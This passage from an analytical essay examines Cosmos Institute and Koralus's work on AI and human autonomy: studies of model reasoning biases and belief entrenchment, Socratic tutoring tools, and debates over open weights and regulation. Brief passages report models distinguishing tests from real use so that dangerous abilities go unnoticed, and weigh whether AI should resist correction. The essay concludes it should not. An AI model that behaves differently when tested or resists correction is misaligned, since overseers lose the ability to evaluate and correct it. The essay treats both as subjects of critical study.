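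The order of the premises also mattered, although logically it should not. Reversing it produced a statistically significant reduction in fallacies in 27 of the 38 models. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies became correct answers, as did 68% of GPT-4.5's. The erotetic theory predicts such an effect, because a statement cannot answer a question that has not yet been raised. However, the older "mental model" theory, which inspired the erotetic theory, predicts many of the same mistakes. The study therefore supports the claim that models err like people more strongly than it supports Koralus's explanation of why people err.

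The newest models in the study, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in early 2025. The study doesn't cover later generations, so the trend may have stopped or reversed since then. The researchers also capped the reasoning models at 2,400 tokens (word fragments) of thinking per problem, far fewer than they can use.

### Do models update their beliefs or entrench them?

Koralus holds that an AI tutor must itself seek the truth. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test part of that requirement without knowing the right answers. Cosmos Institute was one of the paper's four funders and counts it among its fellows' output. The two lead authors, Zhonghao He and Tianyi Qiu, are research associates at HAI Lab, which also lists Qiu as a Cosmos Fellow. Their co-authors Hirokazu Shirado and Maarten Sap work at Carnegie Mellon University and are not on the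 lab's list of members.

The test uses a basic rule of rational belief. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing, but already expects that an hour's thought will raise her estimate to 80%. She should have said 80% at once. A rational reasoner's beliefs will change as evidence comes in, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from the starting belief alone. If b is the starting belief and Δb the change, then for every starting value p:

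E[Δb | b = p] = 0

He and his colleagues fitted a straight line, Δb = β₁b + β₀ + error, to each model's answers. The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. With a score of 0.1, an answer that starts ten percentage points higher tends to rise one point more during the reasoning. A positive score is a sign of entrenchment, the tendency to move further towards what one already believed.

They tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about which papers a conference should accept. GPT-4o rated how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed a belief, and its ratings correlated well with two human raters' on a small sample. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions gave a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for contested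 opinions. A tutor in Koralus's sense would often deal with contested opinions.

Telling a model to think critically hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. Having two copies of a model debate each other was more promising for forecasting, where no score differed significantly from zero, but most debate scores on the other two topics were still positive.

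A positive score could mean that a model started too cautiously and rightly grew more confident as it reasoned, rather than that it ignored evidence. The forecasting results count against this explanation, because higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues could not show the same link for conference papers, and could not check accuracy on contested opinions, which have no agreed right answers. They also did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, or give models new outside evidence to find.

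### Full-stack alignment

The other paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), addresses a problem that better reasoning would not solve. It argues that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm people, because companies, markets and governments also have goals. For example, a person's wish for friendship becomes "daily active users" for a platform and then quarterly revenue for investors. The paper proposes jointly aligning AI and institutions with what people value.

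The paper's 32 authors include Koralus, who directs the lab, and Lehman, Kearns and Wang-Maścianica, who are Cosmos Fellows there. Another author, Samuele Marro, is also at Oxford and started the Institute for Decentralized AI through a Cosmos fellowship for new organisations. Edelman and most of the others work elsewhere. Significant parts of the paper came out of a workshop at the lab in March 2025.

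Edelman and colleagues object to two common ways of telling a machine what people value. Records of preferences show what people chose but not why, so compulsive scrolling looks the same as enjoyment. Written principles can express more of the reasons but are open to interpretation, so an AI told to "be helpful" could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions. They propose "thick models of value", which would record how values relate to one another and what justifies them.

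It reports no experiment of its own and describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical". Its main example is an earlier study by Klingefjord and colleagues, who asked Americans how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. In interviews with an AI, people who began by citing the Bible went on to describe what they would pay attention to, such as whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged which of these considerations were wiser, and 89% thought the process and its outcome were fair.

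That is an impressive level of agreement on a divisive question. But the interview was designed to filter out slogans, and some believers would say that following scripture is itself their value, not a slogan used in place of one. Edelman and colleagues compare their constraints to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence without dictating its content, but here the choice of form seems to affect the content too.

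### The software closest to Koralus's tutor

Three projects are attempts to build parts of the assistant Koralus proposed. The most direct is Inquiry Chat, the first product of HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex*. A coding agent turns a source text into a "shard", a network of questions with background material for each. A chatbot then takes the user through the questions by text or voice and tracks how close the user is to a judgment that none of them would overturn. The release contains two shards from Mill's *On Liberty* and instructions for building a handheld voice device.

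A shard is much narrower than an inquiry complex because its questions come from one text rather than a whole community. A user could answer every question in a shard drawn from Mill without encountering an objection that Mill overlooked. The progress tracker would then show success, even though the user's view might not hold up if someone raised that objection.

HAI Lab's *Writing Anima* (2026) comments on a draft from the point of view of a particular author. The user uploads texts, such as a book by the philosopher Derek Parfit, and the program builds an "Anima" that simulates their author. HAI Lab says a set of comments takes about three to ten minutes. Each comment links to the passages it is based on, so the user can check whether Parfit held that view. The program can run entirely on the user's own machine, which provides some of the privacy and ownership that Koralus wants.

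The third project is the system to supplement Oxford's tutorials, which Koralus is developing with Danenberg and Edward Harcourt, the director of the Institute for Ethics in AI. Danenberg had already co-created Little PAIPer, a platform that teaches AI through Socratic dialogue. The team is asking whether language models can pursue an inquiry towards the truth and choose questions that help people reason through their own positions.

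HAI Lab reports no user numbers or trial results for any of these projects. Inquiry Chat and Writing Anima are working software that anyone can try, but it is not yet known whether they improve anyone's thinking.

### Trials of AI that asks questions

Koralus cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) as an early sign that AI can help people reason. They found that dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. That is a good outcome, but it doesn't show that participants were thinking for themselves. A participant may have given up a false belief because she examined it or because the AI argued better than she could, and the drop in belief would be the same in both cases. If she gave it up because the AI argued well, another system could use the same skill to talk her into a new falsehood.

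*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people identified logically flawed statements more accurately when AI gave feedback as questions than as explanations. This supports Koralus's central idea, although a well-chosen question can also reveal where the flaw is.

*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) reports on a pilot with 14 students in a research methods and statistics course. Those who used a Socratic AI improved in statistics and on eight of nine measures of AI literacy, but not on a standard test of critical thinking. They tended to use the AI to confirm their thinking rather than stretch it. The AI literacy measure that did not improve was the ability to reason about how AI might influence people's beliefs. The pilot was too small to settle anything, but this result is awkward for Koralus, because anyone with an AI tutor needs that ability to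 notice when its questions are leading them toward a particular conclusion.

Users also have to put up with the questions. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a prototype that maps the arguments in a draft and asks the writer about weak connections. Its map overlapped 91.2% with maps drawn by human annotators. In early feedback, one user said the chatbot "let me think for myself", but it sometimes asked about points that users felt they had already covered. Koralus wants his assistant to require as little mental effort as possible, but even this fairly accurate system could be tiresome.

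Researchers have also begun to compare such systems with ordinary chatbots and to record what people do as well as what they end up believing. ELLIS Alicante's *Maike* describes a classroom study that compared a Socratic chatbot with a conventional one in a secondary-school course on the theory of knowledge. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes a three-group experiment on climate change with an assistant that pressed students for evidence but would not decide for them. The researchers logged how often students checked its claims against the sources provided. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025) used similar measures, such as whether people pursued a follow-up question or added ideas that had not come from the AI. Such measures suit Koralus's question better than a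 change of opinion does, and would suit it better still if researchers repeated them weeks later, when students were working without the assistant.

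## Where the collaboration stands among approaches to AI safety and ethics

Many AI safety researchers worry that people will lose control of AI or use it to cause mass harm. Many AI ethicists worry about unfair decisions that nobody answers for. Koralus and McCord worry more that people will stop thinking for themselves, even if AI works as its makers intend. They agree with the other two groups on some questions but disagree on others, especially regulation and open models.

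### McCord's four camps

On Lonsdale's podcast *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?* in December 2024, McCord divided approaches to AI into four camps. His objections to them are spread across several essays and interviews.

- Doomsayers fear that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, McCord objects that they overlook closer dangers, such as propaganda, isolation and lost jobs, and that their fear could be used to justify a world state.
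- Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible. McCord shares much of their optimism but objects that growth cannot tell people what to do with their new powers.
- Regulators want governments to set the rules. Answering readers' questions on the Cosmos Institute blog in 2026, McCord called the EU's AI Act a case of "doctor-induced illness", which only the largest companies can afford to comply with and which does almost nothing about the risks.
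- Techno-authoritarians use AI to control people. McCord, in *How can we develop AI that helps, rather than harms, people?*, cites Soviet bureaucracy and Chinese surveillance as warnings.

Many people in these camps would not recognise themselves in McCord's description. He traces the doomsayers' view largely to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by comparing results. He says its followers multiply a tiny chance of extinction by an infinite loss, so that the danger outweighs everything else. But many people who fear extinction think the chance is far from tiny. They don't need to assume an infinite loss to take it seriously, just as a one-in-ten chance of crashing is reason enough not to board a plane. One reader told the Cosmos Institute that the people worried about existential risk, for all their flaws, were the most truth-seeking practical movement the reader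 knew, and that accelerationists were less truth-seeking.

McCord notes that some accelerationists see AI as a tool for human needs, while others would accept machines replacing humanity. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* goes further and in effect puts the movement in McCord's fourth camp. His list also has no clear place for critical scholars who concentrate on AI's present-day problems, whom Oldenburg and Papyshev treat as one of three main groups in *The Stories We Govern By*.

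Koralus describes his opponents differently. In his 2025 paper, he opposes a "widespread focus on hyper-centralization", both in building AI and in dealing with its risks. His examples, given in a footnote, are *Genesis*, by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, and *The Coming Wave*, by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar. He doesn't discuss what either book argues. He argues that markets and science correct their mistakes better than a central planner could. That is a possible drawback of central control, but the argument doesn't explain how a decentralized system would stop someone from building a weapon.

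Koralus accepts that the state must enforce some measures but leaves open how far it should go. McCord thinks regulation is rarely the best tool and would rather build, fund and teach.

### The joint case for openness and better incentives

Koralus and McCord made their shared case to a general audience with Greg Lukianoff, the president of FIRE, in Reason's *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025). They describe two possible futures. In one, AI becomes a hidden censor as ranking rules bury dissent, companies suppress anything that looks risky, and flattering answers weaken people's judgment. In the other, AI becomes a partner that offers counterarguments and prompts people to check the evidence.

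They take three principles from Mill: everyone makes mistakes, ideas improve when people challenge them, and even true beliefs lose their force if nobody re-examines them. In practice, they want more developers to publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also want users to be able to compare models and move their data between them, because a single dominant model would limit debate even if anyone could inspect it.

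Their example is a child whose asthma might improve with an off-label drug, one that doctors prescribe for a use regulators have not approved. An AI search tool that showed only approved treatments would hide the drug. The danger is real, but the example assumes that the drug works. The child's parents would struggle to distinguish it from unapproved treatments that are useless or harmful, and a tool that hid all of them might protect more children than it failed. The best answer would mention the drug and explain how good the evidence is, which takes more judgment than hiding it or listing everything.

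In 2026, McCord and Koralus argued in *Same Radio, Different Citizens* that nobody can judge what a technology does to people without looking at how it is funded. British, American and Soviet broadcasters used the same kind of transmitter in the 1930s and 1940s, but their funding differed. A licence fee let the BBC broadcast demanding programmes, while American stations had to hold listeners' attention for advertisers and Soviet radio served the state.

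They apply this idea to companies with a framework from the cognitive scientist David Marr. An organisation has an aim, mechanisms that serve it, and an underlying "substrate" of revenue, ownership and incentives. A game studio, for example, might want players to earn mastery through practice. Then investors want growth, so it sells random prizes that let players buy power. Nobody decides to abandon the original aim, but the studio's income now depends on something else. McCord and Koralus propose two tests for spotting such a change:

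- The Transparent Choice Test: could the product survive if its users fully understood how it worked and could easily switch to another?
- The Candid Aim Test: is the stated aim a key part of the best explanation of how the system behaves? If a shop's till has made small errors in the shop's favour for years, fair dealing is probably not its aim.

Outsiders can apply these tests without guessing a founder's private intentions. However, a chatbot could pass both if its maker openly sold flattery and its users knowingly preferred it. The historical evidence is also thin. McCord and Koralus offer no evidence of how radio changed its listeners, and their best example, the BBC, was a national monopoly funded by a compulsory fee. That is an odd model for people who favour decentralization, although they say they are not recommending licence fees.

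The essay also makes McCord's distrust of regulation harder to defend. He and Koralus argue that good intentions can't withstand bad incentives for long, so the remedy must be structural. Law is one of the few ways to change every company's incentives at once. McCord and Koralus instead rely on founders and investors to choose better structures, but a company that profits from the existing ones has little reason to change them.

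### Does openness make AI easier to misuse?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, look for abuse and close accounts.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards achieve little if users can remove them. But the evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses, so it does not show that open models are the main source of the problem.

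Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who gave the 2026 Cosmos lecture, discussed the Mythos model in a conversation with McCord, which the Cosmos Institute published. Anthropic had been tracking its models' growing skill at hacking, but it was not prepared enough when Mythos arrived. Because it had kept the model closed, the company could still decide when to release it. If it had published the weights as soon as training finished, attackers would have had Mythos at the same time as everyone else.

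Koralus makes his own security argument for decentralization. If many people rely on one system, anyone who learns how to exploit it can mislead all of them, and agencies already sell services to get their clients into ChatGPT's answers. A variety of advisers is a good defence against this kind of manipulation, but not against biological weapons, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards.

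Mill does not settle the matter either. The Reason article lists "safety-minded" decisions among the modern forms of censorship, but withholding instructions for a weapon is different from hiding an opinion. Mill himself thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

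Decentralization need not mean publishing every model. In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw quotes a Cosmos essay which accepts that a few companies will keep the most powerful models and that community-run alternatives will never match them. The essay relies instead on many independent institutions that use the models and can push back against their makers. This version is easier to reconcile with safeguards. The fear of concentrated power is also common outside Cosmos. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

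Koralus's proposed assistant could work in a similar way. Users would own their inquiry complexes, the structured sets of questions the assistant draws on, and an outside model would do the heavy computing. But he wants users' requests to that model to stay private without users having to trust the company that runs it. If the company cannot see what people ask, it will struggle to notice when someone asks for help with a weapon. Freedom of thought is a good reason for such privacy, but his plan still needs a way to detect the rare dangerous request without reading everyone else's.

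### Does AI need autonomy to protect ours?

In the January 2026 lecture published by the Institute for Ethics in AI, Koralus asked whether developers may have to give AI a significant degree of autonomy for people to keep their own. The question follows from his view that an AI tutor must itself seek the truth, which requires some independence, including from what its owner wants it to believe.

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have reason to resist giving a system more freedom to act on its own judgment, which is risky if developers cannot reliably check that judgment. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. McCord is closer to these researchers than to Koralus on this point. He told readers he would trust highly capable AI only as far as it remained "corrigible" (open to correction)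 and people could still question and refuse its guidance.

Koralus defines autonomy as self-rule in judging both what is true and what to do, but his argument supports giving AI only the first kind of autonomy. An auditor must be free to report losses that a company would rather hide, but she doesn't need the power to run the company or to stop it from dismissing her. Similarly, an AI system could be free to disagree with people who can still switch it off.

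Keeping the two apart would be difficult, because anyone who can retrain a system can also change its conclusions. A company embarrassed by its assistant's honest answers could retrain it to stop giving them and call the change a correction. Koralus's question is therefore a good reason to limit and record who may alter an AI system's judgments, but a weak reason to let the system resist correction.

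### Fairness and accountability

Koralus shares AI ethicists' concern that those who use personalised influence are hard to hold to account. His example is Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the centre of a scandal over political messages targeted using people's personal data.

Koralus and McCord pay much less attention to fairness. Koralus's theory protects people who use AI, but many of the people AI harms never chose to use it. For example, if an employer's AI wrongly marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, a rejected applicant could have an excellent AI tutor and still be unable to see or challenge the employer's system. She would need an explanation, and someone with the power to make the employer give her one.

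McCord tells accelerationists that growth is not enough, and some ethicists share this view. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, point out that AI companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, and argue that the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth. McCord would not turn to regulation for the remedy, but the AI Act he dismisses bans some AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, which is close to the danger he worries about most.

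Bengio and colleagues have also moved away from fairness. Their 2026 edition drops bias and privacy, which the previous one covered, but gives risks to human autonomy their own section, next to the one on labour markets. Koralus and McCord therefore have more in common with mainstream safety research than the label "doomsayers" suggests.

### Jack Clark at Oxford

Some people are involved in more than one of these approaches. Alignment researchers work at Koralus's lab, and the Cosmos Institute has fellows at leading AI companies and lists Google DeepMind as an events partner. Clark is both a founder of Anthropic and a Founding Fellow of Cosmos.

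HAI Lab's *Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not* (2026) announced a lecture about how people can keep their mental autonomy as AI grows more powerful. The text Clark (2026) later published in *Import AI 458* is as much about the speed of AI development. He thinks AI may be able to develop its own successors within two years, and that there are plausible ways it could kill everyone. He said a coordinated way to slow down would "likely be a good thing", but that companies and countries are competing too hard for one to exist. People can therefore either "explore the future" by deciding what they want from AI, or "retreat from the present" by dismissing it and being forced to react later.

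On extinction, Clark sounds much like the doomsayers McCord criticises. A global slowdown would also require the kind of central coordination that McCord distrusts. He has said he does not want a global regime imposing one model of AI governance on every country.

Clark's main example of AI increasing autonomy was his own newsletter. He gave an AI system ten years of issues and had it turn the research papers they cited into graphs. When he asked for 20 more, it read a few hundred papers and returned some he had never seen. Work that used to take him weeks took minutes, and he then read the new sources himself. The example is persuasive in Clark's case because he had made enough graphs by hand to judge the AI's, but it is less reassuring about someone who starts today and never has to learn how to make them.

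In the conversation with McCord, Clark raised a similar worry about people who have no diary or other private habit of reflection and discover what they think only by talking to an AI. He had found Claude's advice useful when he had already thought about a problem elsewhere. For instance, he once gave it his writing about a tense relationship with his father, and it told him to go and see his father.

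McCord then argued, as an exercise, for deferring to AI completely. People choose and coordinate badly, he said, so it may be negligent to think for oneself when a better-informed system is available. Clark replied that people learn from mistakes, and asked whether someone who achieved things only through AI would still be a person or "a philosophical zombie driven by Claude". This explains why he would not want such a life, but it doesn't answer the harder cases, where one person's mistakes harm others. If a doctor ignores a more accurate system so that she can learn from her mistakes, those mistakes can harm her patients.

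McCord also asked whether Claude makes people better thinkers when they are not using it. Clark described a project where Claude interviewed 80,000 people about their hopes and fears for AI. He expected the interviews had helped them reflect, but said Anthropic had not measured the effect. McCord's question is the right one for an organisation devoted to autonomy to ask, and Anthropic is unusually well placed to answer it because of the data it has.

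They came closest to Koralus's concerns when Clark suggested that Claude might tell someone who keeps discussing a relationship to talk to the people involved. This would be a nudge, and a private company would decide when to give it. Clark called the choice of where to draw the line "a deeply frightening policy question". He proposed that Anthropic share more data and let outsiders help run experiments.

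McCord also reminded Clark of an old line from his newsletter, that the more seriously people take AI safety, the more willing they become to argue for drastic measures. Clark said he now sees the world as more complex and resilient than he once thought, so he puts more trust in many overlapping safeguards than in any single decisive act. That brings him closer to McCord on method, though he still takes the danger of extinction seriously.

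### Are Cosmos's values one outlook among many?

Turner Halle, a reader of the Cosmos blog, objected to McCord that truth-seeking, autonomy and decentralization are moral commitments that not everyone shares. Halle added that China's AI strategy is also explicit and coherent but starts from different premises, and asked how Cosmos was doing anything more than replacing one set of defaults with another.

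McCord accepted that the commitments are substantive but argued that other moral views depend on them. To truly hold a moral view, he argued, a person must be able to endorse it, which takes autonomy. Even a utilitarian, who puts total welfare above individual judgment, must use her own judgment to become one. Truth-seeking matters because any view worth holding must be open to refutation. Decentralization follows because no person or committee is wise enough to decide what is good for everyone, and it leaves people room to make mistakes and walk away from them. McCord thinks China's approach may be coherent but is brittle because it suppresses the means of finding its own errors. He called his position "a bet, not a proof" and said that Cosmos was not offering a final doctrine for every civilization.

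The autonomy argument is the strongest part of the reply, but it establishes less than Cosmos needs. A woman who freely joins a strict religious order uses her autonomy to take a vow of obedience. McCord can say that the vow means something only because she chose it, but he cannot say that she should have kept deciding for herself. He also claims that a good thing becomes a moral good for a person only if that person can in some sense make it their own. Yet curing a baby of malaria is good for the baby, who cannot endorse anything. Autonomy may be necessary for moral commitment without being more important than health, security or a shared way of life.

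The step from human fallibility to decentralization is weaker. Fallibility is a good reason not to trust one authority with everything, but some mistakes also spread when many people are free to make them. McCord says that if someone showed that decentralization led to worse results in an area he cared about, he would have to take that seriously. Biological weapons are an obvious candidate, because people can't avoid the effects of a stranger's mistake with a pathogen. In his Cosmos lecture, Clark predicted that by November 2026 AI would be good enough at biology to add to that risk.
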